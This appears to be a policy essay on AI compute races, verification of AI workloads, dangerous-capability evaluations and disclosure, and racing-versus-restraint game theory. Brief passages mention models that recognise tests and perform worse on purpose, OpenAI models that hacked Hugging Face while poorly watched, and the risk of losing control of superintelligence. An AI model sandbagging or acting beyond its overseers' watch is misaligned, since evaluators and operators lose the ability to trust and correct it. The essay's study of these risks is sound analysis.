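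This came to 286 megawatts for the four buildings, which Epoch AI reduced to about 216 because only about 76 per cent of the racks in the area are reportedly occupied. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's estimated chip sales, allowing four months for installation, to estimate that the three buildings already running held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing performance of an H100, so the total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has about 14 times that computing performance.

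The 90 per cent confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000. If the figure for Colossus 2 were exact, Horinger would have between 3 and 12 per cent of its capacity. The power estimate is probably the more reliable part of the calculation, since Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its cooling model gave 210.5 megawatts for a Google data centre in Omaha, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. But the model also gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, until the analysts realised they had misidentified the cooling equipment.

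Satellite images can also show that a claim is exaggerated, as Corona's did with Khrushchev's boasts. An earlier Tom's Hardware report put the cooling capacity of Colossus 2 at only 350 megawatts, despite claims that the site had reached a gigawatt.

Horinger is clearly much smaller than Colossus 2, but that doesn't mean China has 7 per cent of America's compute. By August, Horinger had received only about 11 per cent of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found two other sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used a dataset that covered 10 to 20 per cent of AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch AI estimates that its database now covers 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a range from 30 to 79 per cent, which still leaves roughly half unaccounted for.

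Outsiders can also predict some future computing capacity. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the start of work on the shell to nearly full operation. Another was under construction in August 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028. Forecasts of chip production cover a whole country. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which its AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. These estimates need frequent updating, because the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

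The comparison with Colossus 2 may reassure an American official, but it could lead a Chinese official to think a decisive American advantage is more likely, which would make an attack more attractive.

### Why compute is an imperfect measure of capability

Better algorithms let a developer train an equally good model with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a site with one fourteenth of Colossus 2's capacity could match the best model Colossus 2 can train today in about two and a half years, without adding chips. The plausible range puts the time between about one and a half and four and a half years.

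If the improvements were public, Colossus 2 would benefit from them too, so the gap between the two sites would remain. A secret improvement would narrow the gap, and no satellite could detect it. But the benefit may depend on how much compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most algorithmic progress since 2012 came from changes that help more at larger scales, and that small models had improved much more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If so, a small hidden cluster would be less dangerous than the average rate of progress suggests.

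A state can also steal a model's weights instead of training its own model, and then it needs only enough chips to run the stolen one. A developer can partially copy a rival's model by training its own on that model's answers. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In either case, observers can infer little about what the copier's model can do from the compute the copier used for training.

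A country's AI capability also depends on its compute for running models, because more chips let it run more copies of a model or let each copy work on a problem for longer. H100-equivalents, the usual unit of compute, measure this capacity poorly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia sold there until April 2025. They count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running models. A rival who counted only H100-equivalents would underestimate how many AI agents those chips could run.

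National totals are also misleading because most AI compute probably does not go to frontier laboratories, according to Epoch AI. Outsiders often can't tell who is using a data centre, because many companies rent. Chinese customers can rent advanced chips from American cloud companies without any cap, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, and researchers don't know how much they use. Satellite images of data centres in the United States may therefore include computing power that Chinese customers are using.

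Finally, a state can hide chips. Epoch AI's analysts may miss sites below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a lot of compute, and some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. Baker and colleagues say a government could also build data centres underground or underwater, or spread one training run over many smaller sites. But hiding chips can create new risks of discovery. An underwater data centre, for example, might require one of the few companies that know how to build one, and its staff could reveal the project.

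### Who has to report, and to whom

Governments have written rules that use compute thresholds, mostly to decide which developers have safety duties. The table describes the rules as adopted.

| Rule | Threshold | Who receives the reports | What a foreign rival can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; clusters above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second | Commerce Department | Nothing. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
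| California's frontier AI law, in effect from January 2026 | Models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The public, with some confidential reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Safety plans and reports on released models, with no duty to publish compute |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models from August 2025 | Models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | European Commission | A public list of the models, but not the confidential documents |
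| China's measures on generative AI services, August 2023 | No compute threshold; covers public services that could influence opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | Names of registered services |

The EU rule comes closest to compute reporting. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and must keep a record of the compute it used, which the Commission can demand. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since August 2026. American companies that sell in Europe report to a foreign but friendly authority. The Act doesn't apply to AI that is exclusively for military or national security purposes, which is the AI a rival would most want to know about.

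The EU threshold is now low for the largest developers. On the assumptions above, Horinger could reach it in less than two days and Colossus 2 in about three hours. The Commission would learn that a model had crossed the threshold, but could not tell from this alone whether it was an ordinary large model or the most advanced one in the world.

China publishes a national total for computing capacity. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) puts it at 788 quintillion operations per second in June 2025, but the total doesn't show who uses the chips or for what. Voluntary disclosure is also incomplete. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no indication of the hardware used for at least 40 per cent of top models.

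These rules may help a government supervise the race among its own companies, but none was designed to inform a rival government. If the United States and China wanted to exchange compute figures, each would also need a way to check the other's.

### Why states rarely accept inspections

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from the same puzzle as Fearon. An arms race wastes money that both sides could save by agreeing to build less, yet such agreements are rare. They argue this is because inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, and what they see may also help a rival attack it.

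Suppose a government would need ten visits a year to be confident that its rival had no banned weapons, but after six it would know enough about the rival's air defences and command posts to plan a successful attack. The rival can safely allow only five visits, so no number is acceptable to both. If the government needed only four visits, they could agree on four or five.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the disarmament of Iraq after the Gulf War, in great-power competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Together, these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq is a clear case because Saddam Hussein had good reason to expect that inspectors would help his enemies find him.

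The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) considers how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely a state's armed forces and economy rely on it. Inspectors have to look more closely if the uses look alike, and they see more secrets in the process if the technology is widely used. Both problems apply to AI in general.

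Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this and doubt that arms control for all AI could work. They think a treaty against building superintelligence would be easier to verify, because the project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can already see, and no economy would yet depend on a system that didn't exist. States could also keep the chips that run military AI away from the sites that train the most advanced models, so that inspectors could visit those sites without learning about military operations. They argue that such a treaty would be so beneficial that states should accept even a fairly high risk of exposing some secrets.

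Separate sites would remove much of the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, probably at little cost if governments planned for them early. But the training site would still contain the model and the methods used to build it. If superintelligence could give its owner a decisive advantage, these would be among a state's most valuable secrets, and an inspector who learned them could help the other side catch up. An inspector would also have to distinguish a forbidden project from the training of the next commercial model, which might use the same chips and much of the same code. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute.

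### How verification could work

Baker and colleagues try to protect these secrets by letting machines do most of the inspecting. Companies would declare which large clusters they owned and what they ran on them. Declaring ownership is less sensitive, and the United States and the Soviet Union made similar declarations about the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Declarations of use would include model weights, data and code. Computers that both sides trusted would examine these and report little more than whether the company had complied.

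This would require four checks:

1. The chips really did the declared work.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody has a large undeclared cluster.

A government that wanted to cheat would choose the method least likely to be detected. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster, the government would hide a cluster, and the overall chance of catching it would be about 30 per cent.

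Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

| Layer | What it could prove | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which model, data and code the chips ran | Chips that resist tampering by the government that controls them |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Taps for the fastest connections and reliable ways to analyse the traffic |
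| Sensors for power use and similar signals, with reruns of some declared work | Whether declared work accounts for nearly all the computing | Accurate predictions of power use, tests for faked records and computers both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about and are willing to report | Evidence of how reliable they would be |
| Interviews with staff | Violations that employees can't hide convincingly | The same |
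| National intelligence | Potentially any violation, even without the rival's cooperation | Findings that other countries can check |

Security features inside the chips would give the most exact information, and some already exist, but their record is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. A state that owns the chips could spend far more on breaking them. Hardware flaws are also hard to fix after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

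Separate taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because engineers could add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. But they are imprecise, and the same percentage error could conceal more computing as data centres grow. If power sensors could account for all but 5 per cent of the computing at Colossus 2, the remainder would be about 57,000 H100-equivalents, or 70 per cent of Horinger's capacity.

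Engineers have made some progress since Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a cluster's network traffic in a way both sides could trust. The design is schematic and does not attempt to find undeclared clusters. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) pursues the sensor approach by measuring the electric current that chips draw. It refers to recordings from Nvidia H200s in which training was hidden inside a job declared as serving users, the kind of deception such sensors would have to detect.

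Inspectors could start by verifying where chips are, which is simpler and closer to practical use than verifying what they do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspections of data centres as feasible today, though they take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspections as relatively established, whereas audits of how much capacity cloud companies provide to each customer are new.

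Whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying also need little new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models, so a large secret project would normally involve many people who might talk. But a government could limit the project to a small, closely watched group, and it would need fewer people as AI took over more of the research.

To find hidden clusters, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. This would work better for new chips than for the millions already sold, some of which inspectors might never trace.

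Even a complete verification system would cover only large-scale work, which Baker and colleagues define as the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. A smaller group could still run a stolen model. As chips and algorithms improve, any given capability will also require fewer chips, so inspectors could not keep it out of reach indefinitely. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems and prepare defences before others can build equivalent ones.

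## What capability evaluations and safety warnings reveal

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, which a chip count alone does not show. If a model breaks into a test network without help, an observer no longer has to guess how good its developer's algorithms are. But developers run most of these tests themselves, often on unreleased models, and within the limits of the law they decide what to disclose about the results.

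Suppose a laboratory finds that its unreleased model can take over a type of server that many hospitals use. A hospital needs to know how to repair the server, and a regulator needs to know whether the model is safe to release. A rival laboratory learns that such a model can be built, because somebody has built one. A rival government learns this too, and that a foreign company could break into its hospitals until the servers are repaired.

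| Form of disclosure | Who learns of the danger | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Published test results | Everyone | A minimum level of performance, often compared with the rival's own models |
| Public warning without scores | Everyone | That the danger is real, and perhaps that the sender is ahead |
| Report to a regulator | Officials | Nothing, unless the report leaks |
| Confidential warning to defenders | Those who can repair the weakness | Nothing, unless the warning leaks or the rival is one of the defenders |

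### Why a test can understate what a model can do

A failed test is usually weaker evidence than a passed one. If a model succeeds at a task in 5 per cent of attempts, a tester who lets it try ten times has a 40 per cent chance of seeing it succeed. With 100 attempts the chance is above 99 per cent, and an intelligence agency might pay for thousands. Models also do better with suitable software tools, good instructions and more time, and a tester who has a new model for a few days may not find the best combination. Safety training can suppress an ability that retraining would restore. Some models may also recognise a test and perform worse than they could.

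A test can also be too easy to show which model is stronger, because every new model gets nearly full marks. The UK's AI Security Institute began with chat-based questions in 2023, then moved to hacking puzzles and later to simulated multi-step attacks, as it explains in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, reprinted by OODA Loop. A test may also measure the wrong skill. Finding a flaw in a program is a different skill from turning several flaws into a complete attack, so a score for the first may reveal little about the second.

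Tests sometimes overstate a model's abilities, for instance because it saw the answers during training or because nobody was defending the simulated network. But a cautious rival will treat a published score as a minimum. Evaluations are therefore better at proving strength than at proving weakness. If a government wanted to show that its AI could not disable a rival's missiles, a failed test would show only that one model had failed that test. Saddam Hussein had much the same difficulty in showing that he had ended his weapons programmes.

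### What developers have to report

California's frontier AI law requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

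The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them for dangerous capabilities and to report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers who sign the code also promise to give the Commission a report on a model's risks by the time they put it on the European market. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

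Under these laws, an incident generally means that something has gone wrong, so a laboratory that discovers in a controlled test that its model can break other people's software has not had one. Neither the California law nor the EU Act requires the laboratory to warn the makers of that software, so the warnings described below were largely voluntary.

Incidents can reveal what planned tests miss, including how well a company controls its models. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI admitted in its own report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A rival could learn that the models were capable hackers and that OpenAI had not been watching them closely enough.

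### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could secure important software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic attributed this to the model's general skill with code rather than to special training in hacking.

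Along with its warning, Anthropic published test results. The model scored 83.1 per cent on CyberGym, a test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 66.6 per cent for the company's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes the comparisons Anthropic also published with OpenAI's and Google's models. The UK institute's own tests confirmed that the model was a step up. Competitors therefore did not have to infer that Anthropic had advanced. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that the company had been most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine these into a complete one.

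Outsiders could check only part of this. SingerLewak's *Anthropic's Mythos Preview* (2026) notes that the strongest claims were hard to test because many of the flaws were still under coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker first and publishes the details later. Publishing the flaws would have been better proof of the model's ability, but it would also have helped attackers.

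The evidence about Anthropic's intentions was weaker. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the company gave up general sales of its best model and committed $100 million in usage credits, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. A developer that cared only about money might have done the same for the publicity, and credits for a company's own product cost it less than their face value. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing", according to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026). Anthropic also meant the restriction to be temporary. In late May it said it planned to release models of this class to all customers soon, once it had better safeguards (9to5Mac, 2026).

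Foreign governments had other reasons for concern. By June the project was expanding to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, reportedly including NATO. Chinese users who install the repaired software also benefit, but a Chinese official could see that a rival military alliance was gaining access to a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Nothing in the announcement could prove that the alliance would use the model only for defence.

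It is unclear whether the announcement made OpenAI move faster. A week later, OpenAI expanded its own programme for giving security researchers access, but that programme had been running since February. Ding points out that the public record doesn't show whether OpenAI changed its release schedule, and that giving defenders more access is not the same as speeding up research.

### The December statement on cryptography

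In July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes in some detail how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use, so publishing the details endangered nobody.

The companies handled their next findings quite differently. On 2 December, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat. The National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Eight large technology companies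 supported the call, according to Paoletto (2026) in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were mathematical, did not affect the official US post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of those standards. Both companies planned to move their systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027.

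A rival learned less from this than from the Mythos announcement, but a laboratory deciding whether to devote a month of computing to code-breaking now knew that the search could succeed and roughly where not to look. Because two companies had succeeded separately, it also had reason to think the discovery did not depend on a trick only one team knew. Without scores or dates, though, it could not tell how much better the unreleased models were than its own, or which company had succeeded first.

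The statement is an ambiguous signal of intentions. The US government learned about the weaknesses before almost everyone else and helped decide what to publish. An intelligence service that wanted to exploit them would also have kept the details secret. But the agencies publicly urged a switch that will make the weaknesses less useful, which a government that cared only about spying would have been reluctant to do. Still, a foreign government could reasonably remain suspicious, because the switch does not protect messages already intercepted and stored.

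The public received a warning that it could not evaluate. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that the experts who could explain the danger were staying quiet while other people panicked.

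### How a warning can speed up a rival

The December statement resembles the kind of warning Ding models, which establishes a danger without giving scores. In the model, laboratory A has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn the public or keep quiet. A is either advanced, meaning it has passed a milestone that its rival could still match, or less advanced. Laboratory B sees only whether A has issued a warning, and then keeps to its planned pace or speeds up, for example by starting a training run earlier.

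The model uses these symbols, shown with the values for an example:

- *q* = 0.6 is the probability that a laboratory with a dangerous finding is advanced.
- *u* = 0.4 is the lowest probability of A being advanced at which speeding up pays for B.
- *b* is A's benefit from issuing a warning.
- *k* is A's cost of preparing the warning, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and *C* = 5.
- *K*<sub>H</sub> = 2 is what an advanced A loses if B speeds up, and *K*<sub>L</sub> = 1 is what a less advanced A loses.
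- *x* is the share of warnings after which B speeds up.
- *z*<sub>H</sub> and *z*<sub>L</sub> are the shares of dangerous findings that advanced and less advanced laboratories report.

For instance, *u* would be 0.4 if speeding up always took 4 from B's payoff and added 10 only if A was advanced. That loss of 4 includes the added risk of rushing towards a capability that B now knows is dangerous, so a warning gives B a reason for caution as well as a reason to hurry.

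A warns if *b* exceeds *k* plus A's average loss from B's response. This gives *z*<sub>H</sub> = (*b* − *K*<sub>H</sub>*x*)/*C* and *z*<sub>L</sub> = (*b* − *K*<sub>L</sub>*x*)/*C*, or zero if negative.

Suppose *b* is 1.4. If B never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would report 28 per cent of their findings. B would then think a warning had a 60 per cent chance of coming from an advanced laboratory, so it would do better to speed up. If B always sped up, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 and gain only 1.4 by issuing a warning, so it would not issue one. Every warning would then come from a less advanced laboratory, and B would have no reason to speed up.

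The outcome lies between these extremes. B speeds up after half the warnings, advanced laboratories report 8 per cent of their findings, and less advanced ones report 18 per cent. The advanced laboratories' share of all warnings is then (0.6 × 0.08) ÷ (0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.18), or 40 per cent. This equals *u*, so B does equally well whether or not it speeds up.

When *q* is above *u*, the general result is that *x* = *b*/*b*<sup>†</sup>, up to a maximum of 1, where

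*b*<sup>†</sup> = *K*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*<sub>H</sub> − *K*<sub>L</sub>)/(*q* − *u*)

Here *b*<sup>†</sup> is the benefit at which B begins to speed up after every warning. It is 2.8 in the example. If *q* is no higher than *u*, warnings never make B speed up.

| | *b* = 1.4 | *b* = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings after which B speeds up | 50% | 75% |
| Findings that advanced laboratories report | 8% | 12% |
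| Findings that less advanced laboratories report | 18% | 27% |
| Warnings that come from advanced laboratories | 40% | 40% |
| Dangerous findings that lead to a warning and then to a faster B | 6% | 13.5% |

A higher benefit leads to 50 per cent more warnings, but it more than doubles how often a dangerous finding ends with B speeding up. An official who checked only the warnings' accuracy and how advanced their senders were would miss this, because both would look the same as before. The share from advanced laboratories stays at exactly 40 per cent only if B has a single threshold. If rivals differ in how much of a downside they see in speeding up, the share rises somewhat, though less than it would if they did not react.

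When *b* is no larger than *K*<sub>L</sub>, the model has a second outcome in which no laboratory issues a warning, for fear that B would take it as proof that the sender was advanced. Ding considers this outcome less plausible because a less advanced laboratory has more to gain by speaking up, so B should not assume that an unexpected warning comes from an advanced one.

### Why rewards for warnings can backfire

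An accident in this model would hurt both laboratories. If A's only reward for a warning is a lower chance of an accident, it won't issue one that makes an accident more likely, since it would also have to pay for the report and risk its lead. A voluntary warning without any outside reward is therefore evidence that the repairs it prompts reduce the risk of an accident more than a faster rival increases it.

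An outside reward removes this safeguard. Suppose the other numbers are as before, but a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders repair the weakness, while B's greater speed raises it by 5 points. If A would lose 20 from an accident, the warning is worth 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 to A, plus any subsidy.

| Subsidy | *b* | Warnings after which B speeds up | Change in accident risk per warning (points) | Change per dangerous finding (points) |
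|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 21% | −1.9 | −0.099 |
| 0.24 | 0.84 | 30% | −1.5 | −0.108 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 50% | −0.5 | −0.060 |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 75% | +0.75 | +0.135 |

A small subsidy helps, because A ignores the harm an accident would do to others and so issues too few warnings. The best subsidy here is 0.24, and above 1.08 the warnings do more harm than good. In *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti study firms that compete to be first to invest in a risky project. They also find that a moderate subsidy for disclosure works best. In their model, policies that promote disclosure by everyone can backfire, especially when competition is severe.

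Real laboratories get outside rewards even when no government pays them. On 27 August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. Days later OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and that it would initially limit the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Investors may take a "critical" rating as proof of a strong product.

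A laboratory's willingness to issue a warning is weaker evidence of a safety benefit when the warning also attracts investors, or when it mainly protects the laboratory's own customers while a faster rival endangers everyone else. This doesn't show that the warnings were insincere or harmful.

### When news of progress discourages a rival

In other models, by contrast, a firm can make its rival give up by announcing progress. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. A firm that learns its rival has made one breakthrough works less hard if it has none itself, because it now expects to lose. If it already has one, it works harder because it now knows the two are level.

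A firm therefore announces its first breakthrough only if it expects its rival to be behind and to stay behind for some time. This is more likely when the research is difficult, which Kocourek measures by what a firm without competitors would expect to earn from the whole project. If that is less than 26.3 per cent of the patent's value, firms announce their first success immediately, unless the rival has already announced one. If it is more than 34.8 per cent, they never announce their first success. Between these figures, each firm sometimes announces and sometimes waits for the other to announce first.

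Ding summarises later work that develops the same idea. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing. Shao and colleagues (2026) consider milestones that encourage a rival by showing that a project is feasible, but also discourage it by showing that the sender has a larger lead. In their model, firms disclose when the discouragement is stronger. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, adds that disclosing results can show a firm's commitment to a project, so a rival may drop out even though the results would help it.

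Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on whether the rival, B, still thinks it could gain something from extra effort. In Ding's model, B can catch up, so news that A has advanced makes speeding up more valuable to B. If A's lead were insurmountable, the same news would make speeding up less valuable, and A would want B to hear it.

Ding's case seems to describe the leading American laboratories better, because they are close to one another. They also compete for many customers and contracts, so a laboratory that loses one has reason to try for the next. OpenAI has said that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That example involves a mathematical result rather than a safety warning, but it shows how quickly a laboratory can respond to news of someone else's progress.

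A Chinese laboratory some months behind could try harder or become discouraged, depending on whether it thought the gap would close. A government that gives up hope of catching up may turn to sabotage, so discouragement among states isn't necessarily good.

Timing also affects what rivals can infer from a firm's silence. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), firms are unsure whether their project is feasible, and they may disclose an intermediate success only early in the race. After a certain point they all keep such successes secret, so a rival can't infer from their silence that they have stopped making progress.

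### Confidential warnings

A laboratory could avoid prompting its rival to speed up by warning only the people who can repair the weakness. In the example with *b* = 1.4, suppose the laboratory can also send a confidential warning that reaches fewer defenders and is worth 1.2 to it. An advanced laboratory will switch to confidential warnings if B speeds up after more than (1.4 − 1.2) ÷ 2, or 10 per cent, of public ones.

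When laboratories can issue warnings either publicly or in confidence, advanced ones report 24 per cent of their dangerous findings instead of 8, about half of them in confidence. Less advanced laboratories report 26 per cent instead of 18, all in public. If a confidential warning lowers the chance of an accident by 2 points instead of 3, the average reduction in risk per dangerous finding rises from 0.06 to 0.58 points. In Ding's own example, adding the confidential channel increases the reduction more than sixfold.

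These gains depend on B learning nothing from the confidential channel, which is hard to arrange. Google, a partner in Project Glasswing, also builds frontier models, so the defenders included one of Anthropic's rivals. Secrets can also leak, as when a draft post about Mythos Preview became public before the announcement because of human error and a misconfigured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

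A warning also has to reach enough of the organisations that must fix the problem. A confidential warning can work for a flaw in one company's program, since that company can repair the program and send out an update. But if a widely used encryption method is weak, banks, phone makers and thousands of other organisations all have to replace it, and no laboratory could tell them all in secret. The companies' private reports to the US government in the autumn of 2026 were therefore bound to lead to some public warning, even if it left out the details.

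A government that receives a confidential warning about a security flaw may want to exploit the flaw itself. The NSA, for example, both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. The US has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws or keep them secret, but Soghoian argues that it leans towards secrecy. A 2021 Chinese rule requires makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, so officials could learn of a flaw before most users do. If a rival suspects the recipient of stockpiling flaws and later discovers a confidential warning, it will find that warning more threatening than a public one.

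A laboratory that reports a finding may also lose its freedom to continue the research. Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the NSA has already made the laboratories shut down AI cryptography research and has proposed rules for future work. A pause could limit the spread of a dangerous skill, but in Ding's terms it lowers the benefit of reporting, so the next laboratory with a similar finding has more reason not to report it.

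A law could require laboratories to report every dangerous finding, but its effect would depend heavily on who received the reports. If all the reports were public, B in the example would know that 60 per cent came from advanced laboratories, and it would speed up after each one. Each finding would then raise the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points, because a faster B would add 5 points and repairs would remove only 3. Ding suggests that an oversight body or an outside evaluator should keep compulsory evaluation records confidential. The records would show which findings laboratories had chosen not to publish, and the body could pass warnings to defenders without announcing who was ahead.

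By contrast, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, because hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. Confidential records held by one government would not give a foreign rival that assurance. Beijing, for example, would learn nothing new about an unreleased American model and would have to trust an American agency to act on the records.

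## Agreements to slow down and whether they can hold

Rivals who have learned how dangerous their AI systems are may both want to slow down and still keep racing. Whether promises would help depends on what each rival would do if it were certain that the other would slow down. It would still race in a prisoner's dilemma, but it would slow down too in an assurance game, which some writers call a trust dilemma.

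The table shows the payoffs to one side. The other side's are the same.

| What this side does | If the rival slows down | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down (both games) | 10 | 0 |
| Races in a prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 1 |
| Races in an assurance game | 2 | 1 |

In both games, each side gets 10 if both slow down and 1 if both race. In the prisoner's dilemma, a side gets 2 more by racing than by slowing down if its rival slows down, and 1 more if its rival races. This is a commitment problem, because each side would race even if it knew its rival's plans perfectly.

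In the assurance game, let *p* be the probability that the rival will slow down. The expected payoff is 10*p* from slowing down and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so a side slows down if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. Two governments that both wanted to slow down would therefore race if each thought the other had a 5 per cent chance of slowing down. Uncertainty about the rival's intentions can decide the outcome only in the assurance game.

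A government may also be unsure of its rival's payoffs. A rival that would get 12 by racing alone will race, so *p* cannot exceed the chance that the rival has the payoffs of an assurance game.

### Which game is the race to superintelligence?

The numbers for the assurance game come from Katzke and Futerman, who argue that the race to superintelligence is a game of this kind. They start from the beliefs of those who advocate an American race: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. On these assumptions, a racing state's rivals may attack before it finishes. If it finishes, it may lose control of a system strong enough to defeat any army, including its own. Even if it keeps control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower everyone else in the country, so an American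 victory could end the democracy that the race's advocates wanted to protect.

A state that expected all this would prefer that nobody built superintelligence. Modest confidence that its rival was holding back would be enough for it to hold back too, so Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

How confident each side must be that the other will hold back depends on how bad it would be to win alone. If racing against a restrained rival were worth 9 instead of 2, each side would have to be 50 per cent sure of the other's restraint, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Some of the dangers also shrink once the rival has stopped. A state that races alone has more time to be careful, and a rival that hasn't noticed the project has no reason to attack it. Katzke and Futerman partly answer this by arguing that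 a system can give a decisive advantage only if it improves extremely fast, and that such a system would be hard to control even without a race. But a leader who expected to be in charge of the system might be attracted by the power it would give them over the rest of the country.

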